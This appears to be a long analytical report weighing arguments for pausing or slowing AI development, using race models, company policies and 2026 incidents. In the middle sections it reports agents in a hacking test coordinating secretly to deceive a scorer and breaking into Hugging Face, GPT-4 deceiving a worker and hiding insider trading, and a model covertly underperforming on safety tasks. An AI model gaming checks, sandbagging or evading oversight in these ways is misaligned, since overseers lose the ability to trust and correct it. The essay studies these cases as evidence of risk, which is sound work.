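Their result doesn't determine how low the limit should be. Koh and Sanguanmoo think the 2023 open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments now looks premature, because more powerful models have caused no significant harm and have taught people a great deal. But they wrote this in early June 2026, before that summer's break-ins, and a good outcome doesn't prove that the risk was worth taking.

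### Does a pause make progress more abrupt later?

Chips and algorithms may keep improving during a pause in AI development. When the pause ends, developers can use all the accumulated improvements at once, and progress may be faster and more dangerous than if they had never stopped. This build-up is called an overhang. Bostrom lists it among the ways a pause can backfire, and adds that people would have had less chance to get used to weaker systems.

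Gan calculates the effect of a delay when safety research achieves nothing. The lab stops capability research for a year at the start of the takeoff period, then goes back to spending half of its compute on it. By then it has four times the compute, so at first it progresses twice as fast as it would have at the same level of capability. By the end it is still about a third faster. The remaining development takes 11 months instead of 18, so the lab reaches the final level only about five months late.

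In this model, the overhang cancels more than half of the delay, yet the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to about 70%. Waiting adds 0.03 to the total hazard because the initial model is fairly safe, while moving faster through the later stages subtracts 0.20 because the lab spends less time with its most dangerous models. A pause that starts after month 12.8 raises the chance of catastrophe instead.

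This result assumes that step hazard doesn't depend on speed, which people who worry about an overhang deny. A lab in a hurry has less time to examine each model before it trains the next. In Gan's example, the step hazard adds up to 0.69, and the pause lowers the total hazard by 0.17. If the faster pace made each step 25% more dangerous, it would cancel that reduction. That could easily happen with progress between a third faster and twice as fast.

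The overhang will also be smaller if chip production falls because companies that can't train new models buy fewer chips. AI Impacts' conclusion that progress speeds up after a limit on compute applies when the limit ends suddenly.

A regulator can prevent the rush by limiting capability research after the pause as well as during it. In learn-then-replay, the lab has four times the compute when it resumes, but uses only enough to follow its original path and spends the rest on safety research. This requires the regulator to tell safety research from capability research, which Gan admits is difficult. Even if a fifth of the compute spent on safety also advanced capability, a year's pause for safety research would lower the chance of catastrophe by 49 percentage points, compared with 55 if none did.

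## Does a delay still help when rivals keep going?

Gan's plans need a regulator who can tell a lab how to use its compute, and no government has that power over every developer. A developer that delays alone can make its own system safer, but only while it stays ahead. Once a rival overtakes it, the danger depends on the rival's precautions. A slowdown could last much longer if all the leading developers joined and could check on each other.

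### Why each developer cuts safety

Suppose two developers are equally close to AGI, and each can either be careful or cut safety work to go faster. If AGI arrives safely, the winner gains 100 and the loser 20. In a catastrophe both get nothing. A careful developer's system has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe and a hasty developer's has 30%. A hasty developer always beats a careful one, and otherwise each has an even chance of winning. The average payoffs are:

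| | B is careful | B cuts safety |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A is careful | 54 each | A gets 14, B gets 70 |
| A cuts safety | A gets 70, B gets 14 | 42 each |

A and B face a prisoner's dilemma. Each gains by cutting safety whatever the other does, so both cut it and end up with 42, although they would each have had 54 if both had kept it.

A higher risk of catastrophe can remove the incentive to cut safety when a rival is careful. If a hasty system caused a catastrophe 60% of the time, cutting safety against a careful rival would bring only 40, so neither of two careful developers would gain by doing it. With these payoffs, the incentive disappears at a 46% risk. Tan cites a study by Abraham, Kavner and Moon with a similar result. But each developer still has to trust the other to be careful, because against a hasty rival a careful developer would get 8 and a hasty one 24.

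### How much safety a race removes

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which developers choose how much safety to give up. Each of n teams has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and picks a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety finishes first. Its AI then succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster otherwise. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. If e is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

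Suppose first that nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. A team that gives up a little safety, ε, raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of a rival is worth e × s to it. But it would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case it has made its own AI riskier by ε. The gain and the loss balance when

s = μ/(en)

or at full safety if that comes to more than 1. With two teams, full enmity and μ = 1, each team chooses a safety level of one half. The paper's formulas give these probabilities of disaster for μ = 1:

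| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Less enmity between teams always makes the race safer, and having fewer teams usually does. The race becomes more dangerous when teams know their own or each other's capabilities. A team that learns it is weak has a reason to take more risk, and a leader that sees a rival close behind has to cut safety to stay in front. When everyone's capability is public, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by the level of enmity, e, up to a maximum of 1.

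Skill matters more when μ is larger, because a team then gains relatively little by skimping on safety. With two teams, full enmity and μ = 3, the three risks fall to 0%, 15% and 30%. Extra teams usually raise the risk, but they lower it when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability, because a weak team is then less likely to win.

AI companies can compare one another's released models on public benchmarks, so the last column is probably closest to the real race. The percentages themselves mean little, because the model assumes that every safety precaution slows a team down and that a team with none is certain to cause a disaster. Real developers have some safety methods that barely reduce capability, or even increase it, and would use those in any race.

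### A catastrophe that deters nobody

One might expect developers to hold back if the catastrophe were bad enough. Tan argues that in a close race they won't. Let V be the value of AGI to the winner, I the cost of deploying it, D each developer's loss in a catastrophe and π the probability that the AGI is aligned. If the loser gets no share of the prize, the payoffs are:

- Deploying first: πV − (1 − π)D − I
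- Letting the rival deploy: −(1 − π)D

The catastrophe appears in both lines, so it cancels out when a developer compares them. Deploying first is better whenever πV is greater than I, however large D is.

Suppose π is 80%, deployment costs $1 trillion and a catastrophe would cost each developer $20 trillion. A developer will deploy to beat its rival if the prize is worth more than $1.25 trillion. It would come out ahead on average, counting its own losses in a catastrophe, only if the prize were worth more than $6.25 trillion. The two developers together would come out ahead only if the prize were worth more than $11.25 trillion. Tan calls the range between the first two figures the "suicide region". With a prize of $5 trillion, for example, the developer that deploys loses $1 trillion on average. It deploys anyway because it would lose $4 trillion if its rival did, although both would lose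 nothing if neither deployed. Doubling the cost of a catastrophe makes the region bigger, because it raises the second figure to $11.25 trillion and leaves the first unchanged.

D cancels only because Tan assumes that if one developer waits, the other immediately deploys an equally dangerous system. That may be true when neither developer is ahead. But if the rival needs another six months and uses them for safety research, waiting lowers the risk. In Tan's formula for alignment, with λ at 0.5, π would rise from 80% to about 84%. A lead therefore restores some of the deterrence, since the prize needed to tempt the leader to deploy would rise from $1.25 trillion to about $2.4 trillion, and would be larger still if D were larger.

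Tan also shows how good intentions can speed up a race. Suppose a developer believes its own AGI has an 80% chance of being aligned and its rival's has a 70% chance. By its own estimate, deploying first would then reduce its expected losses from catastrophe by $2 trillion. That is more than the cost of deployment, so the developer would deploy even if the prize were worthless. Tan finds this reasoning in statements by Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk. The reasoning is sound if the developer's belief is correct, but two rivals who each believe they are the safer one can't both be right.

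One of Tan's remedies is to make each developer post a deposit, which it loses if it deploys without a safety certificate. Removing the distortion completely would require a deposit of 2D, or $40 trillion in this example, which Tan admits nobody could pay, but a smaller deposit would still help. The other remedy is to promise the loser part of the prize, and a 44% share would be enough here.

### Spending a six-month lead

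Suppose the leading developer has AGI ready six months before its only rival. The leader's system carries a 20% risk of catastrophe, and every three months of safety work cuts that risk by a fifth. The rival will launch in month 6 whatever the leader does, and its system carries a 30% risk.

| Leader's delay | Who launches first | Leader's position afterwards | Risk if only the first launch is dangerous | Risk if both launches are dangerous |
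| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | Leader, month 0 | 6 months ahead | 20% | 44% |
| 3 months | Leader, month 3 | 3 months ahead | 16% | 41% |
| 12 months | Rival, month 6 | 6 months behind | 30% | 36% |

The three-month delay lowers the risk by four percentage points if only the first launch matters. The leader gives up half its lead, and everyone waits three months longer for the benefits.

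The twelve-month delay postpones AGI by only six months, because the rival launches in the meantime. It also raises the risk by ten percentage points, and the leader loses its influence over how people use the first AGI. If the leader published its safety methods and the rival adopted six months' worth of them, the rival's risk would fall to about 19%, slightly less than if the leader had launched at once.

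The ranking reverses in the last column, where a careless launch is dangerous even if someone else already has AGI. The rival's 30% risk then applies in every case, so the leader does best to take its time over its own system. The usual objection to a long unilateral delay therefore depends on whether the first AGI can protect the world from the second. That is plausible for a superintelligence, but much less so for a system only slightly better than its rivals.

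Bostrom finds this kind of pause relatively attractive, as long as the leader keeps its lead. It needs no regulator, and it can't become permanent because it ends when a competitor catches up. If the evidence of danger is strong by then, the competitor may agree to stop as well.

A company can also take precautions without using up much of its lead, as Anthropic did by postponing pretraining while its other research continued.

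### How long the leads are

No American company seems to be far enough ahead to delay six months without losing its lead. Bostrom wrote in early 2026 that it was unclear who was ahead, and that any lead was a few months. In November, Anthropic's lead on Epoch AI's index lasted about a week.

The American lead over China is longer. At the start of 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range from four to fourteen. A few months earlier, it had put the average gap between open-weight and closed models at about three months. Most leading Chinese models are open-weight, so the two gaps should be similar, and the difference shows how rough such estimates are. Both estimates also predate the faster progress of 2026, which makes a lag of the same number of months a larger difference in ability. They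 cover only released models, and American companies may be further ahead with their unreleased ones.

China is much further behind in making chips. The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now or never moment* reports an analysis, cited by Anthropic, that projects Huawei's total computing power at 4% of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Chinese labs stay closer to the frontier than this suggests partly because, according to Anthropic, they use smuggled chips and rent American ones in foreign data centres.

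### Anthropic's dropped pledge

In its 2023 safety policy, Anthropic pledged not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. It dropped the pledge on 24 February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives competition as the main reason. It says that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the responsible ones would lose their ability to do safety research.

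Anthropic (2026) adds some practical reasons in its announcement. Its models passed most of the quick tests of dangerous biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but the results didn't show that the risk was high either. Laboratory trials took so long that stronger models were available before the trials ended. The US government had become less interested in regulation. No company can yet meet the research organisation RAND's highest standard for protecting models from theft.

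Anthropic kept its existing safeguards but narrowed its promise to delay. It will still hold back a highly capable model, roughly one that could double the pace of AI progress, if there is clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. It will also delay if every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures and Anthropic's own are weaker.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the critic thezvi treats the change as a question of trust and asks how far Anthropic broke its promises. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on the new policy, replies in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the old one always allowed for revision if other developers didn't make similar commitments. It did, but Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that the first version allowed this only in an "extreme emergency". Anthropic later widened the exception, and it did not correct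 people who thought the pledge was binding.

Williams and Freund fear that Anthropic is now more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks, and that the 11 other companies with similar policies may weaken theirs. An actual pause would also have shown the world that Anthropic took the danger seriously. They still prefer the new policy, because they never thought Anthropic was likely to pause and would rather it were honest about that. They add that if the problem is collective, Anthropic should be pressing harder for regulation.

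The payoff table supports part of Anthropic's case. A developer gives its rival a reason to be careful by promising to match the rival's caution, not by promising to be careful whatever happens. But Anthropic's other condition, a clear lead, will rarely be met while competitors tie its best model within days. Anthropic postponed pretraining in November without such a lead, so it is evidently still willing to delay, though outsiders can no longer point to a promise that it will.

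### Would slowing down help China?

Many American politicians oppose a delay because they think rivals would get ahead. In September 2026, President Trump dismissed calls for a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", according to The Straits Times' *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI* (2026). *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) reports that House Speaker Mike Johnson ruled out a moratorium because America would lose its edge. This view draws on an older belief that the first country to reach AGI would gain irreversible dominance. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces part of the Biden administration's chip policy to this belief.

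Amodei shares much of this fear. He said his toughest dilemma was that China might not slow down too, and The News International's *China hits back at Anthropic CEO's AI slowdown call* (2026) quotes his warning that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger to the world. He proposes slowing down at home while denying China advanced chips, so that America can delay longer without losing its lead. The newsletter ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* objects that Anthropic treats its beliefs about China as dogma and ignores contrary evidence.

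If the gap is about seven months, a three-month delay by all the American companies would leave them four months ahead. They might keep more of their lead than that. Anthropic and the US government accuse Chinese labs of distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a better one, and a lab that relies on this would have less to copy if American releases slowed. Nobody has measured how much less. A delay of a year or two would need either Chinese cooperation or very effective chip controls.

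Chinese officials reacted angrily to Amodei's September essay. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that the commerce ministry called it proof that America was pursuing "technological hegemony". The telecoms analyst Xiang Ligang said that Amodei admits he will eventually need China's cooperation, yet wants to hold China back and widen the American lead. This tension makes an agreement harder but doesn't rule one out, since the United States restricted technology exports to the Soviet Union throughout the Cold War and still signed arms control treaties with it.

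China has shown little sign of wanting to slow down. On 2 December 2026 Gao Wen, who sits on the country's AI strategy committee, told a forum in Hong Kong that "development is paramount". Faisal (2026), in *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research*, adds that Gao wants regulation to make AI trustworthy without restricting its progress. His position is compatible with shared safety standards but not with a joint pause.

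A common reply to the argument about China is that a lead is worth little if the winner can't control its system. In Chen (2026), *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*, Chinese experts similarly say that no winner escapes the risks. They are right, though they have an obvious interest in saying so. In Tan's model, too, a catastrophe harms the winner as much as the loser. A lead can still be useful, because the leader can use it to work on safety. But a country that refuses to give up any of its lead, however dangerous its systems become, gets no safety from being ahead.

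### Other ways a delay can backfire

Bostrom lists more than a dozen dangers of a pause, including a build-up of unused chips and algorithms. Several involve AI development moving elsewhere. A pause in one country may push it to less cooperative states or less careful companies. If the rules exempt national security, it may move into military projects, with more destructive aims, less outside scrutiny and perhaps worse alignment work. The shift to military projects seems one of the more serious dangers, because governments seldom restrict their own armed forces. The EU's AI Act, for instance, doesn't apply to military AI.

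Badly designed rules can also produce what Bostrom calls "safety theater", in which companies fill in forms and the real risks stay the same. Even a serious rule can go wrong. Williams and Freund explain that under Anthropic's old policy, admitting a model had crossed a danger threshold would have forced the company to add very expensive safeguards or stop, so it had an incentive not to admit it. A law that stops training at a certain level of danger would give every developer the same incentive, unless someone else measured the danger.

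Temporary limits sometimes become permanent. In 2005 Swiss voters approved a five-year ban on growing genetically modified crops, and parliament has repeatedly extended it. But biologists who called for a halt to some genetic engineering experiments in 1974 agreed the following year to resume them under safety rules. The biologists had a specific question to answer and wanted to get back to work, while the Swiss ban had broad public support and cost farmers little. Bostrom similarly expects a pause to last too long if it comes from a political movement against AI rather than from officials solving a practical problem.

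A ban is most likely to become permanent if it is worldwide, because no country would be left to show the others what they were missing. Strict enforcement could also create a surveillance system that governments misuse, while without it some countries would cheat or accuse one another of cheating. These are good reasons to give a pause an end date and a clear purpose, but they aren't reasons for a company not to delay its own model by a few months.

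### Do the rules protect incumbents?

Economists call it regulatory capture when companies shape regulation to suit themselves. The Global Times, a Chinese state-backed newspaper, accused Amodei of seeking "regulatory monopolies", and Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University noted that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-weight models. Chip controls that weaken those models would help Anthropic's business.

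Fixed compliance costs favour large companies, as they did under the GDPR. Testing and paperwork that cost $20 million a year would take 0.2% of revenue at a company that earns $10 billion and 40% at one that earns $50 million. Rules can avoid this by covering only the most capable models, as the AI Act's extra duties do. Anthropic also recommends sparing smaller developers in its policy.

A waiting period for models that advance the frontier would work against the leading companies, because a company catching up wouldn't have to wait. Strict security or licensing requirements are more likely to favour the leaders, since a newcomer would have to meet them before it could compete at the frontier. A rule requiring developers to prevent misuse after release would hurt open-weight developers most, because they can't prevent it.

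If a company would profit from a rule, the rule may still be right, but there is good reason to get the evidence for it from people who wouldn't profit.

### Checking on a joint slowdown

A joint slowdown avoids the prisoner's dilemma only if each side can tell whether the other is keeping to it. Bostrom suggests that America and China could suspend large training runs for a fixed period and let inspectors confirm that the biggest AI data centres are idle. Each side would need to know where the other's advanced chips are, including smuggled ones, and to spot a secret data centre before it could produce a decisive advantage. If cheating took four months to produce that advantage and inspectors noticed it within one, the other side would have three months to respond.

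Inspectors can fairly easily verify that chips are idle, but idle chips can't be used to serve customers or do safety research. If the chips keep running, inspectors have to determine what they are computing, and even people inside a company find it hard to tell safety research from capability research. Work on better algorithms is even harder to monitor because researchers can do it with few chips.

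Tan expects verification to calm a race in its early stages, because a developer that can see its rival is years from AGI has no need to hurry. Near the end, the same information could speed the race up, because a developer that sees its rival about to win may deploy an unsafe system first. Armstrong and colleagues also found that knowledge of rivals' capabilities raises the risk. Inspectors could reduce this danger by reporting only whether each side is complying, not how good its models are. Tan would also guarantee the loser a share of the benefits, so that coming second is no longer a disaster.

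## How do safety researchers and their critics weigh delay against harmful deployment?

A joint slowdown would be hard to negotiate and police, so it needs a strong reason. The usual reason is that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. Until 2026, the evidence for this risk came mostly from theory and staged experiments. In the summer of 2026, AI agents attacked real companies, and in the autumn outside evaluators published their assessment of one developer's safety claims.

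### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI ran tens of thousands of AI agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Each agent had to exploit a particular flaw in a piece of software and bring back a "flag", a string of data that proves the break-in. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart. But some tasks were impossible by mistake, and agents looking for a way to cheat on them noticed one another's traces in a shared store of software packages. They then used the store to exchange messages.

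Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reconstructed what happened next. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Within hours they worked out how to generate the flags without breaking into anything, but they believed the scorer would also check how they had got them, so they set out to deceive it. About 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, apparently to learn how the scoring worked. As far as the investigators know, OpenAI had never built the check the agents were trying to get around.

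Agents joined the attack even though they recognised it was outside their task. Some risked failing their own tests to gather information for the group. Agents disguised some of their commands in about 7% of the transcripts that investigators evaluated, though only on a small scale. OpenAI didn't know about the breach until a week after it happened, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

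The attack is good evidence that agents can coordinate against their developer's wishes and that the developer may not notice. It is much weaker evidence about the risk of catastrophe. The agents were working toward a passing grade, and nothing in the investigation suggests that they were seeking power. Amodei acknowledges that nobody was hurt and that the economic damage was minimal. He worries that a more capable swarm with the same goals could, within 6 to 12 months, take over much of the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Even if this forecast came true, the outcome would fall well short of human extinction.

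The attack also happened during a test, so a longer wait before release wouldn't have prevented it. Better isolation might have.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four similar but less severe cases, in which Claude models got into real systems after a misconfiguration connected them to the internet. The company's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed one of the four, a January incident that it found in August. A later search of 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious.

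### METR's review of Anthropic

In August 2026 Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk that misaligned models would cause catastrophic harm from "very low" to "low", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that estimate for METR, the independent evaluator, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

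This matters because of how Anthropic's argument is built. In Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the company considers it very unlikely that its models have a severe misalignment that it hasn't found. If one did, Anthropic rates it only "somewhat likely" that it could prevent catastrophic harm. Suppose there is a 10% chance of such a hidden misalignment and a 40% chance that the safeguards would then fail. If there is a 1% chance that the model is capable of causing a catastrophe, the total risk is 0.04%. If a later model has a 50% chance of being that capable, the risk is 2%, or fifty times as high, although alignment and safeguards are no worse than before. (I.e. 0.1 × 0.4 × 0.5. All these inputs are invented.)

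Jurkovic and colleagues' review was light, based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, which covers models up to mid-July. METR had much more access for a second review in November, on the risk from AI automating AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agrees that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

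METR's findings support people who want time before much stronger models arrive, since a safety case that relies on the models' weakness will stop being valid as they improve. The findings don't support the view that the models of mid-2026 were about to cause a catastrophe.

### From Grace's essay to the employees' letter

In December 2022, hardly anyone in AI safety was working on slowing AI down. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, complained that researchers were willing to attempt to design a perfectly good superintelligence but dismissed coordination between people as too ambitious. Among other objections, researchers argued that slowing down would hold back careful companies the most, that it would antagonise friends at AI labs, and that regulators wouldn't understand the technology. Some thought safety work would be most useful just before dangerous AI arrived, so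 an early delay would gain little.

Grace's main reply was that restraint is ordinary. Countries have held back nuclear power, genetically modified food and human cloning, and they coordinated little explicitly on cloning. American regulators barred human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the bacterium was killing about 500,000 people a year. These examples show that people can stop a valuable technology, but they are less reassuring about whether people stop the right ones. The vaccine ban may have been a terrible mistake. Cloning also gives a country no military advantage, which makes it easier to give up than AI.

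In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. It asked all labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the labs refused. Tens of thousands of people signed, including the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk. No leading lab paused, and Musk founded an AI company of his own that year. In May, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, but the statement didn't ask them to delay anything.

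In the letter *Pacing the Frontier*, of 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to back an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. They asked for the means to slow down, not for an immediate halt. The 2023 letter had more or less assumed that such means existed.

By September the case had reached the companies' leaders. Amodei gives two reasons for changing course: AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors, and the Hugging Face attack had shown what misaligned swarms might do. Cotra (2026) notes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing some of their reinforcement learning to improve safety.

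### Was 2023 too early?

Amodei still thinks a pause made little sense in 2023. He argues that models then couldn't act coherently as agents, or deceive and cheat to any significant degree, so studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He calls current models an almost endless gold mine for this research by comparison.

He is probably right about the experiments. Suppose safety research lowered the probability of catastrophe by 2% a year in 2023 and lowers it by 20% a year now. Six months of work in 2023 would then have achieved what researchers can do today in just over two weeks. Nobody knows the real rates, but it is easy to believe that research reduces the risk faster now than it did then, and political patience for a pause is limited.

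But he overstates how little there was to study. During tests before its release in March 2023, GPT-4 told a human worker that it had a vision impairment and so needed help with a test designed to keep out bots. Later that year, Apollo Research put GPT-4 in charge of a simulated investment fund, where it traded on an illegal tip and then hid this from its manager. The testers contrived these situations and set up the temptation, but the model's behavior was still deception, and it gave researchers more to learn from than the comparison with bacteria suggests.

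The signatories of the 2023 letter wanted time for experiments, but also for shared safety protocols audited by outside experts and for capable regulators. Such institutions take years to build, however clever the models are. In September 2026, Cotra wrote that it was premature to talk of auditing companies' promises to slow down, because the science of loss of control was still "nascent" and had no settled methods of measurement. Starting this work in earnest in 2023 might have left auditors better prepared, but it didn't strictly require a pause and would have taken longer than six months.

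### An open-ended ban

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has worked on alignment for more than twenty years, want to stop superintelligence for as long as it takes. Their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that building one with anything like present techniques would lead to human extinction. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a proposal from the same institute, turned this into a draft treaty led by the United States and China:

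- Nobody may train a model with more than 10²⁴ operations, which is about three times what OpenAI used to pretrain GPT-3.
- Training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations need approval and monitoring.
- Anyone with more than 16 advanced chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, has to keep them in a monitored facility.
- Research that advances AI towards superintelligence is illegal.
- People can go on using existing models, and developing narrow systems such as self-driving cars.

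The research ban is the most intrusive part of the proposal, but the limits on compute wouldn't work for long without it. If algorithms kept improving threefold a year, then after three years a legal training run could achieve what would take 27 times as much compute today. Scher and colleagues think the ban could be enforced because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this research.

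The halt could last decades. Conditions for ending it might include a years-long record of solving alignment problems and a consensus that the methods would work on a superintelligence. MIRI argues against learning by doing because the hardest problems may appear only in systems so capable that humanity couldn't recover from a mistake. If so, incidents like the Hugging Face attack are of limited use as practice. The argument is serious, but it also makes it unclear what alignment researchers would work on to build their record during the halt.

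Scher and colleagues argue that even readers who doubt the book's near-certainty should support a halt, because nobody would accept a 10% chance of extinction in any other field. The comparison with nuclear safety is fair but incomplete, because it leaves out the deaths that AI might prevent. On Bostrom's figures, preventing those deaths can justify a good deal of risk if only people alive today count.

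### Ten years

The AI Futures Project published *AI 2040: Plan A* in 2026. It is a scenario in which the American and Chinese governments agree to slow down, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. The AI Futures Project presents it as a recommendation and not a forecast. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who co-wrote it, explains four principles in an interview with Rodriguez and Cox (2026):

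1. Buy time by preventing AI from rapidly improving itself.
2. Make AI research transparent, so that outsiders can check it. Companies would share "everything but the model weights", Kokotajlo says in Axios' *First look*.
3. Spread AI widely and let other companies and countries catch up, so that no small group controls it.
4. Keep the slowdown reversible. If the deal collapses, the parties destroy the data centres built since it began, so that a new race wouldn't start with ten or a hundred times the compute.

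The plan includes a long pause in the mid-2030s, once AI outperforms top human experts. Life would still change quickly in this scenario, with the economy growing by as much as doubling in a year and only 8% of Americans still having jobs by 2036–37.

Kokotajlo has three reasons for wanting years instead of months. A capable misaligned AI might hide its aims until it no longer needs to, so developers can't rely on testing to find their mistakes. They will probably have to stop and redo some training several times on the way to superintelligence. And safe methods may need more compute or time than less safe ones. He thinks human researchers alone probably couldn't finish the research even in a decade, but vast numbers of aligned AIs might do it in a few years.

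The plan therefore depends on getting trustworthy help from AI before anyone has solved alignment for superintelligence. GPT-6 Astra's covert underperformance on safety tasks shows how that could go wrong. But a decade leaves time to discover such behaviour and retrain the model, which a three-month delay might not.

Kokotajlo puts the chance of a total catastrophe at about 15% even if governments adopt the plan, and his team puts the chance that they will adopt something like it at 5–20%. He thinks that under current conditions AIs are more likely than not to turn on people. If the risk were 55% without the plan and 15% with it, a 5–20% chance of adoption would lower the overall risk by 2 to 8 percentage points. If one accepts his estimates, that is a large reduction for a plan that will probably never be adopted.

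Some critics find the plan too weak. One commenter under the announcement would rather stop researchers from sharing their ideas at all, since somebody might publish an algorithm that makes superintelligence possible on modest hardware. Someone replied that the plan does try to slow algorithmic progress, and that restricting speech would make it harder for the public to judge the dangers. Another commenter would aim for a delay of more than 25 years and use the time to make people more intelligent. Kokotajlo doubts that such enhancement could reach most of the population even in 60 years.

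### Pacing without a pause

Amodei rejects a general pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". He believes that developers can build AI safely, that its benefits are great, and that authoritarian states must not get there first. His September essay proposes three steps. First, companies give outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. Democratic countries then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and finally they seek an agreement with China. In November he added an outline for legislation, which includes risk assessments, testing, embedded evaluators, limits on AI improving itself, and a wait of 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one.

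By Gould and Bostock's estimate, such a wait is much shorter than the extra year or two Amodei hopes for. The rest would have to come from the agreements in steps two and three, and he hasn't yet estimated how many months those would add.

### People who would not slow down

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, whose firm invests in AI, wrote in a 2023 manifesto that any slowing of AI would cause deaths, and compared preventing life-saving AI to murder. He had earlier called it superstition to think that AI could develop a mind of its own and kill people, because people build, own and control it. The first argument is sound if AI would save those lives. A later event undermines the second: for several days, nobody was controlling the agents that attacked Hugging Face, though they may not have had minds of their own in any meaningful sense.

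Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make a more careful case against delay. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that even if AI improves quickly, organisations will take decades to adapt to it, as they did with electricity, giving society time to respond to problems as they appear. They would rather make institutions more resilient than restrict who may build AI, because they fear that restrictions would concentrate power and leave the world with a few points of failure.

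Much of the Hugging Face incident fits their view, since ordinary security engineering could have kept the agents apart. Its weak point is internal use, because a company that applies its newest model to its own research doesn't have to wait for hospitals and banks to reorganise.

Others doubt that AGI is near. If it were thirty years away, a delay of some months now would achieve little. Kokotajlo answers that predictions of deep learning stalling have a terrible record. His median date for the full automation of AI research is the end of 2028. That date could easily be wrong, but progress in 2026 has made it harder to dismiss.

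### What the disagreement rests on

| Position | Delay | Assumption that drives it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | Until alignment is solved, perhaps decades | Starting risk: present methods almost certainly lead to extinction |
| AI Futures Project | About ten years | Safety productivity: months are too short, but years with aligned AI helpers may be enough |
| Amodei | 60–90 days per much stronger model, and a year or two in all if possible | Rivals: a full stop would hand the lead to authoritarian states |
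| Bostrom, on the person-affecting view | Often between none and about 15 years | Who counts: people alive today, who die while they wait |
| Andreessen | None | Starting risk: close to zero |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | None | Starting risk: low, because AI spreads slowly enough for society to adapt |

Beliefs about the starting risk explain less of this disagreement than one might expect. In 2023 Amodei put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong for human civilisation at 10–25%, and Scher and colleagues call 10% unacceptable. He differs from them because he expects a year or two of research on current models to reduce the risk greatly, and doesn't expect every rival to stop. If he came to think that alignment research was making no progress, his risk estimate would be a strong argument for their treaty. If MIRI's researchers became convinced that work on today's models carries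 over to superintelligence, they would have much less reason to insist on decades of delay.

### What surveys show

The largest survey of AI researchers dates from late 2023, when AI Impacts, which also published Grace's essay, questioned 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues. Scher and colleagues cite its finding that 38% gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction. The answers depended heavily on the wording. One group was asked how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power, and its median answer was 5%. Another group was asked how likely a human failure to control AI was to cause the same outcomes, and its median was 10%. Failing to control AI is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction, so the second figure should be lower. Most researchers probably don't have a firm number in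 mind.

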